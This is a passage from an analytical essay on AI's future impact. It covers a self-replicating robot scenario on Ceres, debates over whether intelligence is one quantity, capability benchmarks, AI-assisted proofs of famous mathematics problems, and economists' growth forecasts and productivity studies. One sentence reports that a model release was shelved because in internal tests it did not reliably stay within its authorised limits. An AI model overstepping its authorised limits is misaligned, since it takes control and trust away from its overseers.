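| 2055 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2060 | 5 | 320,000 |
| 2065 | 10 | About 10 million |
| 2070 | 20 | About 10 billion |
| 2075 | 30 | About 10 trillion |

In this scenario, there are roughly as many robots on Ceres by 2070 as people on Earth. By 2075, the robots have built data centres for ten trillion digital minds that work on science and technology, and a trillion of the robots serve as their laboratory technicians. Newman estimates that this would be about a million times as much research as humans do, which implies about ten million human researchers.

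The dates depend mainly on the doubling time. If it stayed at one year, the number of robots would reach ten trillion in 2085, only a decade later. If each doubling took five years, it would reach ten trillion in 2205.

Heat would probably limit their number before then. If each robot used one kilowatt, including its share of the factories and data centres, ten trillion of them would heat the surface of Ceres to about 230°C, unless they built enormous radiators. A trillion would heat it to about 10°C. That would still be more than a hundred robots per person alive today, so the lower limit makes little difference to the argument.

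Parts that the robots could not make themselves would be a bigger problem. If each robot needed one kilogram of computer chips from Earth, the owners would have to send about 10,000 tonnes by 2065 and ten billion tonnes by 2075. A single part they could not make could stop the doubling, much as a weak link limits an economy. Chip factories are among the most complicated factories ever built, and they rely on suppliers in many countries.

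Newman's route can lead to a 10 without any single machine being smarter than a person. Another of his readers points out that the robots might not need human-level abilities if they could build copies of themselves and correct their own errors. Whoever owned them would control far more industry than everyone else on Earth combined, as long as the robots obeyed.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

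Scott Alexander and Pinker argued at length in autumn 2026 about what greater intelligence could achieve. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and gave his arguments in writing instead. Alexander answered with his own open letter, and Pinker replied in November.

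In his first argument, which Alexander quotes in full, Pinker says that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Robbins (2026) responds to the fear of smarter machines by asking, "Smarter at what?" and gives Pinker a point for this argument.

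Two other essays make similar objections. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticises Sam Altman for writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources put into it. By that rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. But nobody has shown that intelligence can be measured on a scale where equal steps are equal amounts. The other essay, in Persuasion, compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, and notes that a machine that passes the bar exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job.

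Alexander replies that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, and that he needs only that sense. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a given test. Researchers have found similar patterns in humans, rats and other animals.

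Alexander also mentions a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which "proves" that machines can never be larger than humans. A snake can be both longer and shorter than a person, depending on how one measures, but a cruise ship is still bigger. Alexander grants that today's AI is better than humans at some things and worse at others. If it keeps improving, he expects it to overtake them even at the things it does relatively badly.

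The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Newer models usually have more data, more computing power and better training than older ones, so their scores would rise together even if the tests measured separate skills. The figure also covers only abilities that researchers know how to test, so it gives little reason to expect a model that is superb at mathematics to be equally good at winning an election.

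However, the argument for a 10 does not need a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers anticipated this objection and argued that it would be enough for AI to have one ability that helped it build better AI, if other important abilities tended to improve along with it. Wang warns of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans, and nobody can say what that number would measure, but the argument does not depend on it. A system that was better than every human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and engineering would be just as powerful even if psychologists considered those skills unrelated.

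Alexander also attacks Pinker's record. He says that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was, and that later models overcame the failures Pinker and others had pointed to. According to IT之家, Pinker admitted in his September letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust his forecasts, but they don't settle whether his account of intelligence is right.

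### What thinking cannot speed up

Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer with examples from mathematics, because proofs don't require experiments. A medical project might need four years of thought and six years of experiments. An AI system that did the thinking instantly would cut the total from ten years to six. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, and still ran them one after another, the project would take three years. Greater intelligence would make the project more than three times as fast, but no increase in thinking speed would shorten the time patients take to respond to treatment.

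Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the same point in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given problem if everything else stayed the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, more intelligence might be of little use without enough laboratory equipment, data or time, or without a regulator's permission.

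In some cases even perfect reasoning gains very little. Amodei gives the example of a chaotic system, in which tiny errors grow until they ruin any forecast. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

Amodei still predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, about ten times the usual speed. That would be a very large impact, but far from the instant omniscience that Pinker objects to. Amodei also expects AI to find ways around some of the obstacles over time, for example by designing better experiments or new laboratory methods.

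These limits affect how quickly AI could transform the world more than whether it could dominate it, because humans face the same shortage of data and the same chaotic weather. To gain control, AI would only have to use the available information better than its human rivals do. Its advantage would still be small in any contest where luck or physical resources mattered more than planning.

### Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth

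The philosopher David Thorstad challenges a different part of the argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim that needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered.

He expects improvements to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and he thinks a single bottleneck, such as slow experiments or scarce hardware, could hold back progress. Chips also can't keep shrinking forever. To support the claim that growth would be rapid, Chalmers pointed out that a modest difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to an enormous difference in what they could design. This example shows at most that intelligence brings large returns near the human level, not that the returns would stay large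 over many further rounds of improvement.

Thorstad also argues that much faster hardware has produced only steady improvements in what computers achieve. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a constant rate. That seems to rule out an explosion driven by hardware alone, but steady gains can still be decisive. If each doubling of computing power added 50 points to a chess program's rating, eight doublings would add 400, enough to score about 91% against a player with the program's original rating under the standard formula.

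His objections most weaken the case for the fast route, in which AI goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman within a few years. They weaken the case for Newman's route much less, because it allows decades for slow progress to add up and much of the AI's power comes from the number of machines. Persuasion, which also rejects runaway self-improvement, argues that virtually every real process eventually levels off. Alexander agrees that AI will level off at some point, but sees no good reason to think this will happen just before it reaches human level.

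## Are AI systems still becoming more capable?

Alexander and Pinker disagree about what AI progress will lead to, but hardly anyone in the debate thinks it will continue forever. For AI to fizzle, progress would have to level off soon. The main measures showed little sign of that by late 2026, but they would give little warning of a plateau, and several are now too easy for the best models.

### Why a plateau is hard to see coming

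The lower half of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Suppose that some measure of capability starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. With nothing to limit it, it reaches 2^*t* after *t* years. If it can never exceed a ceiling *L*, the simplest S-curve, called a logistic curve, gives

*y* = *L* / (1 + (*L* − 1) × 2^(−*t*)).

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
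|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

In year 6, the measure is 64 without a ceiling and 60 with a ceiling of 1,000. Few tests of AI are accurate enough to detect a 6% difference. Yet the curve with the ceiling reaches half its ceiling only four years later, and by year 14 it has almost stopped rising. So even if an exponential curve has fit the data well so far, we can't rule out a plateau. The good fit is no reason to expect one either, since the early figures fit a much higher ceiling equally well.

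Overall AI progress could also continue after any one method of improving models levels off, as long as developers keep finding others. Until about 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more text with more computing power. They have since made large gains by letting models work longer on each problem and by using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

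### Five measures

The best-known measures come from Epoch AI, the ARC Prize Foundation and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
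| ARC-AGI-2 | Below 5% (March 2025) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It then fits a curve relating an AI system's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, regardless of how long the system itself takes.

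Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so the horizon had doubled roughly every four and a half months since GPT-4. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that it had doubled faster since 2024, every 89 days. Two months later METR corrected its method and cut recent values by up to 20%. A 20% cut amounts to only about five weeks of progress at one doubling every four months.

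Horizons are much shorter if the system has to be more reliable. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The UK AI Security Institute estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. If the 50% horizon grows at the same pace, models take a little over a year to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length.

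METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its collection has few tasks that long. The best-known evidence of exponential progress therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since spring 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this ceiling by combining dozens of tests. Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

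where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the test's difficulty, and *a* how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. It then looks for the values that best fit all the published scores. As models master the older tests, harder ones can take over, so the index can keep rising.

According to Epoch, the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since spring 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by almost 16 points a year, so the index shows no slowdown. But the index's scale is arbitrary, and a steady rise in points doesn't necessarily mean a steady rise in usefulness. Also, many of its tests are in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

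The ARC tests are supposed to measure how well a system learns something new. In ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few examples of coloured grids that change according to some rule, and has to apply the rule to another grid. In ARC-AGI-3, it enters a simple game without instructions and has to work out the goal by playing. Humans can solve all the games.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. Astra may be close to human level at these games, but its score depends on the software as well as the model.

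FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, which cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The two scores in the table therefore come from slightly different tests. But the corrections can't explain most of the increase. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model as good as Astra would have scored about 57%.

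Epoch has declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that models score too close to 100% for the test to distinguish between them. Tier 4 scores will now stay flat, but only because models have already solved nearly all of the test's problems.

### What AI has proved in mathematics

Unsolved problems don't run out in this way, but claims to have solved them need careful checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had only found existing solutions that the owner of a website about the problems had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model did solve a fairly well-known Erdős problem by disproving the unit distance conjecture.

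Many later claims come with proofs in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks every step of such a proof against basic axioms. If there is a gap, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it looks to a person. But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. For example, if the code defined prime numbers wrongly, the kernel could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

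The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a smooth flow that does break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to write and check it in Lean, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*.

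OpenAI's proof covers versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The institute accepts these versions, but the proof doesn't settle whether a fluid could break down without one. In November, mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. That month, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and New York University's Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The two had accused OpenAI of using their ideas, an accusation OpenAI denies.

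**The October papers.** On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results came out without full verification.

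OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Number theorists have closely examined one of the results, a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof combined well-known ideas in a surprising way and introduced no new concepts, which mathematicians had expected a proof to need.

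The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge announced on 20 November has passed much stricter checks. The Lean community certified it the next day. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 of the proof's files compiled without errors, and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two separate tools confirmed that its statement matched the existing definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

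Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong. The checks also covered a generalised version of the hypothesis for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

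However, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody yet fully understands the proof. The Clay institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize.

The proof was also partly human work. Alpöge chose the approach, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the result seems to have needed his expertise, unlike other recent results. He says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

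These results are strong evidence that AI was still improving at mathematics in late 2026. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the Riemann Hypothesis, although its attempt led to a new result on a related question. According to thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 35 days before Alpöge announced his proof, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 as a possible date for one.

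### What could slow progress

Developers may be running short of text to train on. Epoch's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text written by people, and projected that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In mathematics, models can partly make up for a shortage by learning from their own proofs that Lean, a proof checker, accepts, but this doesn't help in fields without such a test.

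Electricity and chips could also run short. Epoch's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, and that power and chip production would limit them before data did. In September 2026 the largest working data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest site's capacity doubled every year, it would need about 15 reactors' worth of power by 2030. Companies can divide training among several sites, but they would still need the electricity and investors willing to pay for it.

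The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the gains will be worth the cost. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that under the standard scaling laws, a model's error is roughly proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05, so halving the error takes about a million times (2^20) as much computing.

Ord also thinks some of the recent gains from reinforcement learning were cheap only because developers had used so little of it before. When it made up 1% of a model's training cost, doing ten times as much raised the total cost by only 9%. Once it makes up half the cost, doing ten times as much makes training 5.5 times as expensive. In 2026 he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

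The rise in Epoch's index has not slowed so far. Epoch also found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Ord and Epoch could both be right, because Ord is concerned with the cost of building a better model than any before it, while Epoch's price figures show how cheaply others can match an old one. Data up to September 2026 also can't refute a forecast about 2027.

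The mathematics results show how quickly costs can fall. Alpöge and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI used about $15 million worth of computing power on Navier–Stokes, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If that leaves out failed attempts, and each had cost as much as a successful one, the true figure would be about eleven times higher, still far below $15 million. But most of the October problems were presumably easier than Navier–Stokes, so only part of the difference reflects cheaper AI.

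AI systems are still less reliable on long tasks. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord found that METR's early results roughly fit a simple model in which an AI system is equally likely to fail at any point in a task. Under that model, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of just under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was even shorter than the model predicts, at about an eleventh of its 50% horizon instead of a third. So a company that needs 99% reliability could find AI useful only for short tasks, even if the published horizons keep doubling.

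High test scores also overstate how much real work AI can do. METR (2026), in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, asked people who maintain open-source software to review code that AI systems had written for a popular programming test. The reviewers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the test. The code came from models released up to 2025, so newer models may do better.

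Some of the October mathematics had a similar problem. A mathematician quoted by Information Age found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A proof can pass Lean's checks without helping anyone understand the subject, and that understanding is much of what mathematicians want from a proof.

Understanding AI suggests models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including AI research. These views are compatible because planning a wedding is a task Acemoglu would call hard to learn.

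### Marcus and LeCun

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks work well on problems similar to their training data but fail unpredictably on new ones. He thinks developers should combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

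The strongest reason to doubt that neural networks stopped improving in 2022 is that models have become much better at problems designed to be unfamiliar. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, and no model could have copied a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from its training data.

Marcus could answer that the mathematics supports his other claim, that the most reliable systems will be hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs. Claude's proof is credible only because Lean, a symbolic program, checked it. Marcus may be right, but developers are already building hybrids, so his claim gives little reason to expect a plateau.

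Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants AI to learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He has also argued that a model that writes one token at a time will go wrong in long answers, because each token adds another chance of error.

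The Riemann proof is a strong counterexample to this last argument. Lean would have rejected the proof if any of its 17 million lines had contained an invalid step. Claude could succeed because software could find its mistakes. LeCun's argument is stronger for tasks where nobody catches mistakes in time.

His point about the physical world is stronger, since neither proofs nor programming tests involve handling objects. If he is right, language models could surpass people at most office work and still be unable to run a factory or repair a roof. Machines could not do every job until someone developed another kind of AI. That would delay the explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, but it would not make AI a fizzle.

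### What a plateau would look like

A disappointing model is weak evidence of a plateau. GPT-5 disappointed many users, but the Epoch index has risen by 17 points since then. Much stronger evidence would be the index rising by less than five points a year for two years while developers kept training larger models. If developers had stopped training larger models, a slowdown might only mean that they had run out of money or electricity.

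New tests would show a plateau more clearly than old ones. AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost 0% to over 60% in six months. If models still scored below 10% in 2029 on several tests published in 2027, although ordinary people could pass them, the models would probably have reached a real limit. METR could also look for a plateau using tasks that take people weeks. It would be especially important if the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time stopped growing, since most employers need AI to succeed much more than half the time.

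The price of a given level of performance matters too. If the best models stopped improving but became ten times cheaper every year, people would keep finding new uses for them. If prices also stopped falling, Acemoglu's assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating would look much more reasonable.

Observers would also have to check that developers were still trying to release better models. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Such decisions could keep public scores flat for a year while companies' internal models kept improving.

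## Do more capable systems change the economy?

Whether AI ends up as an 8 or a 9 depends largely on how much capable systems change the economy. Most economists expect much better AI within a few years but growth only slightly faster than today's.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about both in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the researchers' list of famous economists.

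### What the forecasters expect

Each forecaster divided 100% among three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; robot taxis drive anywhere people can | 47% |
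| Rapid | Outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents; robots can help in any home or factory | 14% |

Karger and colleagues told forecasters to consider what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

The slow scenario already looks too slow for programming, though not for robots. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks in March 2026, although those tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs. Another expert panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger's forecasters did, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

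The next table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in American GDP.

| Group | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall growth forecast is 2.5% for both periods, higher than the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect for the next few years. Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median forecast is close to the 30% in the explosive-growth models.

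### Is 3.5% too low?

In the rapid scenario, AI can outperform every freelance programmer and run a laboratory that finishes years of research in days. The median economist expects the economy to grow one percentage point faster as a result. The last decade in which American growth averaged more than 3.5% was 1992–2001, according to the survey's shorter online version, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

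The forecasts for 2025–2029 are a poor test of what economists believe, because they end before the date the scenario describes. By the late 2040s, however, firms would have had access to this AI for at least fourteen years. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy in this scenario would be 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. In the simple weak-link model with an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by 25% if AI does only a fifth of all tasks for free and nobody changes jobs. A fifth seems low for machines that outperform people at most tasks.

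The comparison is somewhat unfair to the economists, because their overall forecast already includes a good deal of AI progress and the scenario only requires AI to match human costs. They also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in this scenario, which alone would take about half a percentage point a year off growth. They expect labour productivity to grow by 4% a year in the late 2040s, twice as fast as in the slow scenario.

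In their written answers, economists most often justified their modest forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the time needed to build power stations and data centres. These are good reasons to doubt a boom by 2030 but weaker reasons to doubt one by 2050. AI that could do the work of programmers and clerks could also do much of the work of installing AI. If growth stayed near 3.5% for that long, something other than AI's lack of skill would have to be holding growth back, such as laws that require a human, customers who prefer one, or a shortage of robots.

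Karger and colleagues suggest another possible explanation. The survey displayed historical data prominently, so forecasters may have stayed too close to the past.

Even the AI experts' 5.3% is only 2.3 points above their overall forecast. AI would be a strong 8 if growth were the only measure, but the rapid scenario's effect on work might be closer to a 9. The median economist gives about a 10% chance that fewer than 45.5% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left it.

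### What economists disagree about

Growth could turn out high or low because AI progresses faster or slower, or because the economy does better or worse at a given level of AI. Karger and colleagues separate these with the law of total variance. If *Y* is growth and *S* the scenario,

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]),

where E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] is the average spread of growth within a scenario and Var(E[*Y* | *S*]) is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. They then divide each part into the uncertainty that individual forecasters express and the disagreement between forecasters. For this purpose they merge the slow and moderate scenarios. The table gives the results for economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029.

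| Share of total variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement among economists makes up only about 16% of the variance, and nearly all of it is about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI. Economists also disagree about the pace of AI progress, with a quarter of them giving the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less and another quarter giving it 20% or more. But if one economist gives it 6.7%, another gives it 20%, and both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points.

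The result therefore depends on the economists all believing that even rapid progress would have a modest effect. If they all thought rapid progress would bring growth of 30%, their forecasts would differ by more than 3.5 percentage points under the same two probabilities, and the pace of AI would matter a great deal.

This helps explain why Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Cunningham's comparison included people in the AI industry whose growth forecasts are much higher than the survey's medians. They could disagree with economists mainly about the pace of AI progress, even if economists disagree among themselves mostly about its effects.

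The scenarios also combine office work with robotics, so two economists may picture different machines when they imagine "rapid" progress. The calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this made little difference, because the written answers showed similar assumptions. If they are right, a more capable AI model alone would not change most economists' minds, but evidence from workplaces might.

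### What happens when programmers use AI

Programmers provide the best early evidence because many of them adopted AI quickly and their work leaves detailed records. METR has run trials in which experienced open-source developers list the tasks they plan to do, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

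METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the earlier trial now needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the true gains are probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which are the kind that would show a large gain. As AI improves, this kind of trial becomes harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without it.

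Company records avoid that problem but create others. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, as the company did for its target. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for approval.

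The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 109% increase. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers whose use of AI did not change in the same month. Their preferred estimate is 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with use.

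Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted AI, give increases of about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically clear. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the increase in early 2026 to the company as a whole. Estimates from the same records therefore range from about 14% to 109%, depending on how much of the company-wide rise one attributes to AI.

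The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the engineers do not seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured how much the additional code was worth to customers. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on how much developers could use it. The gain was only about 12% in older parts of its code, compared with 44% in newer parts.

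### From code to finished software

Writing more code is useful only if it leads to software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The economists matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The table shows the combined effect of AI that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

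| Stage | Output after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

People still have to decide what to build, check the code and prepare a release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If both have equal weight, the next stage produces

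*Y* = [½*x*^(−3) + ½*h*^(−3)]^(−1/3),

where *x* is the work that arrives from the previous stage and *h* is human effort. Starting from 1 for each, doubling *x* raises *Y* by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. More code therefore helps very little unless AI also takes over some of the later work.

He and colleagues show how a company might achieve that. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company responded mainly by letting AI do more of the checking. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This suggests that companies can remove some weak links, although flaws that make code insecure or hard to maintain could take years to appear.

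Demirer and colleagues also found little sign that users benefited. The number of new apps rose sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, rose more gently in Google Play and hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four.

Perhaps most of the additional apps are bad, or people may need more than three months to find the good ones. The data are not yet enough to distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use, where AI may be most valuable.

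### Profits, revenue and young workers

Surveys of companies show a similar gap between using AI and gaining from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit is a poor measure of AI's effect on the economy, though. If AI cuts costs at every law firm, competition may lower prices, and profits could stay flat even though clients get more legal work for their money.

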